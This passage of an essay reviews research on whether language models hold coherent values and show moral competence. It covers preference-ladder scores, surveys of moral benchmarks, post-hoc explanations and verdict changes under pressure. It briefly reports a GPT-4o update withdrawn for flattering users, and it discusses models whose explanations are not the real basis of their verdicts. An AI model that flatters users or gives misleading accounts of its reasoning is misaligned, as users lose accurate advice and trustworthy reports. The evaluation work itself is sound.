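*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) is the most direct test of coherence. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had asked models to choose between pairs of statements about the world, and found that the models' preferences were orderly, and more so in larger models. Ajayi and her co-authors tested whether those preferences would extend to new statements.

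Suppose a model prefers a world in which a town has a good hospital to one in which the national economy grows slightly. If we make the hospital excellent and change nothing else, the model should still prefer the hospital. If it chooses the economy instead, its preferences are circular, because it prefers the excellent hospital to the good one, the good one to the economy, and the economy to the excellent one.

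The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, ranging from worst to best. They asked each model to choose between every version and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair, swapping the order of the options in half of the trials. This gave each model 3,000 curves, each showing how often it chose the seven versions of a statement over one fixed statement. A curve passed if it never fell as the versions improved. For example, a curve failed if the model chose the fourth version in ten trials and the fifth in nine.

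The headline scores are the shares of curves that passed, so a higher score is better. (Lazar's essay describes them as the share with violations, but the paper defines them as the share without.) GLM-4.5 Base, which was trained only to predict text, scored 10.1%, and the best models scored between 70% and 80%. The average across 16 configurations was 59.5%. The table compares some of these scores with the share of curves that showed a statistically reliable trend. "Reasoning on" means the model worked through the question before answering.

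| Model | Curves that never fell | Curves with a reliable trend |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning on | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5, reasoning off | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| GLM-4.5, reasoning on | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning off | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | 87.4% |

A curve fails if it falls at any of its six steps, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that one choice in five was incoherent. If falls were independent, a model whose curves fell at about one step in 27 would score 80%, and a model whose curves fell at about one step in three would score 10%.

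A model can also pass without responding to the ladder, because a flat curve never falls. Opus 4.6 had unusually flat curves. Although 80.1% of them passed, only 58.0% showed a reliable trend, so at least 22% passed without one. A flat curve can be reasonable, since someone might prefer saving lives to any improvement in their own finances, but it is weaker evidence of coherence than a curve that rises when it should. On these two measures together, GLM-4.5 with reasoning off did better than Opus.

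The base model's 10.1% also needs careful interpretation. The model's curves nearly always had a trend, so it wasn't choosing at random. The researchers also scored it differently, using the probabilities it gave to each answer instead of the answers themselves. If they used those probabilities directly as the points on its curves, many curves could have failed because of tiny dips that would disappear in a count of 20 answers.

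When the models had to choose between two versions of the same statement, they picked the better one about 97% of the time, so their failures didn't come from misunderstanding the ladders. They ranked an excellent hospital above a good one when comparing the two directly, but their choices didn't always reflect that ranking when the alternative was something else.

Reasoning before answering improved the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4, raising the smallest model's from 25.3% to 58.2%, but it lowered GLM-4.5's score. Larger models weren't always more coherent, since the middle-sized GPT-5.4 did better than the largest.

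Scores also varied by subject. With reasoning on, the models averaged 89% on "life and species" and 39% on personal freedom. Lazar suspects that models are more coherent on subjects close to their later training, when companies shape their character. This would matter a lot to users with unusual problems, but the evidence is thin, with only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion.

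Ajayi and colleagues think a coherent agent would score close to 100%. People might score well below that, but the full test has 420,000 choices, so comparing models with people would require a much shorter version. The test also concerns preferences between states of the world, and Lazar doesn't expect these to match what a model would do in practice. A low score is a reason to doubt that a model's advice reflects settled values, but it doesn't show that the advice is bad.

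### Competence or imitation

A model trained on thousands of advice columns might produce good advice by imitating them. If the manager's question is a familiar one, she may not care, because good advice is useful however it was produced. She has more reason to care when her question is unlike anything in the columns, because imitation may then fail in ways she couldn't have predicted from the model's earlier successes.

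Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models, found through searches between March and July 2025. Only 41% of the papers measured whether verdicts were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions. All but one tested verdicts, and 75% compared them with a reference such as human judgments. Nearly all (96%) used fixed cases, which a model may have seen in training. None investigated whether the reasons a model gave were the basis of its verdict.

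Snoswell and colleagues propose looking for a *reasonable* agent instead of one whose verdicts match a supposed right answer. Such an agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them adequately, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. Kilov and colleagues cite this survey and a 2026 *Nature* roadmap for evaluating moral competence, by Julia Haas and others, for the view that competence involves picking out what matters and reasoning from it to a sensible conclusion. On that view, a correct verdict isn't enough, because a model might reach it without doing either.

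Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, thinks we can set aside the question of whether language models have inner understanding. He assumes that they have no genuine moral agency, and asks whether they behave enough like a human moral agent for us to use them. To do so, they must respond to morally relevant facts, be open to revision and give people satisfactory explanations. His ten criteria include "corrigibility" (people can correct the system) and "normative integrity" (the system stays faithful to a set of values while resisting biases from its training data).

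Brophy prefers normative integrity to strict consistency because a good adviser should sometimes treat cases that look alike differently. This is a good point about the two residents, since Thursday's resident might have a history of walking into traffic. But it also gives a careless adviser an excuse for any inconsistency. We need a way to tell whether the verdicts differ because the cases do. The housing judge has to show a relevant difference between the cases when she distinguishes a precedent.

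He also accepts explanations that a model constructs after reaching its answer, provided they are intelligible and appeal to sound values. Such explanations may satisfy a user in the case at hand, but a user who relies on them could easily mispredict the model's next verdict. MINT describes a 2025 study by Samway and colleagues of more than 50 models and 640 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whom a runaway tram will kill. The models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained their answers afterwards.

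Researchers could test for this without looking inside a model, which should suit Brophy. Suppose a model decides that the tenant whose flat flooded should get the deposit back, and explains that the flat was unfit to live in. The researchers could then describe a tenant who left a habitable flat to look after his sick mother. If the model decides that he should get his deposit back too, the flat's condition can't have been the whole reason for the first decision. The model might still give a good account of why both tenants should win, and the researchers could test that account on a third case. An imitator could pass a few rounds by luck, but passing would become harder as the cases became less familiar.

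### Remembering and correcting verdicts

In the three tests by Lazar's group, the model answers each question without seeing its answers to the others, so the tests don't measure whether it remembers its earlier verdicts or revises the wrong ones. It is as if 1,000 copies of the housing judge each decided one case without communicating. Their verdicts might still agree if the copies had the same settled outlook, and the tests measure that agreement. But no copy could know that another had already chosen 48 hours as reasonable notice for an inspection, or notice that yesterday's verdict about noise was a mistake.

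The unrelated chats in the 1,000-case test show whether old conversation distracts a model, but not whether the model keeps to a relevant verdict 50 messages later. To test that, researchers could show a model its own earlier verdicts and then present a case that doesn't fit them. A good judge would explain how the new case differs, or admit that an earlier verdict was wrong and change it, rather than ignore the conflict or repeat the mistake for the sake of consistency.

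Testing a model under pressure from a user is harder, because sometimes the model should change its verdict. Suppose it gives 80 acceptable verdicts and 20 unacceptable ones, and a user replies to each with "Are you sure?" If it reverses half of each group, it corrects ten bad verdicts but makes 40 good ones unacceptable, leaving only 50 acceptable verdicts. A model that never changed its mind would keep all 80, but it would ignore the manager when she finally mentioned the prison camp. A useful test would mix empty objections with real ones and count how often the model changes its verdict in response to each kind. OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, which shows why a company should run such a test before releasing a model.

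Models may also fail to request a missing fact. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers, and only three tested whether a model can detect that it needs more information. Most of the others posed a fixed scenario and collected one reply, so a model could not request the resident's history from the manager.
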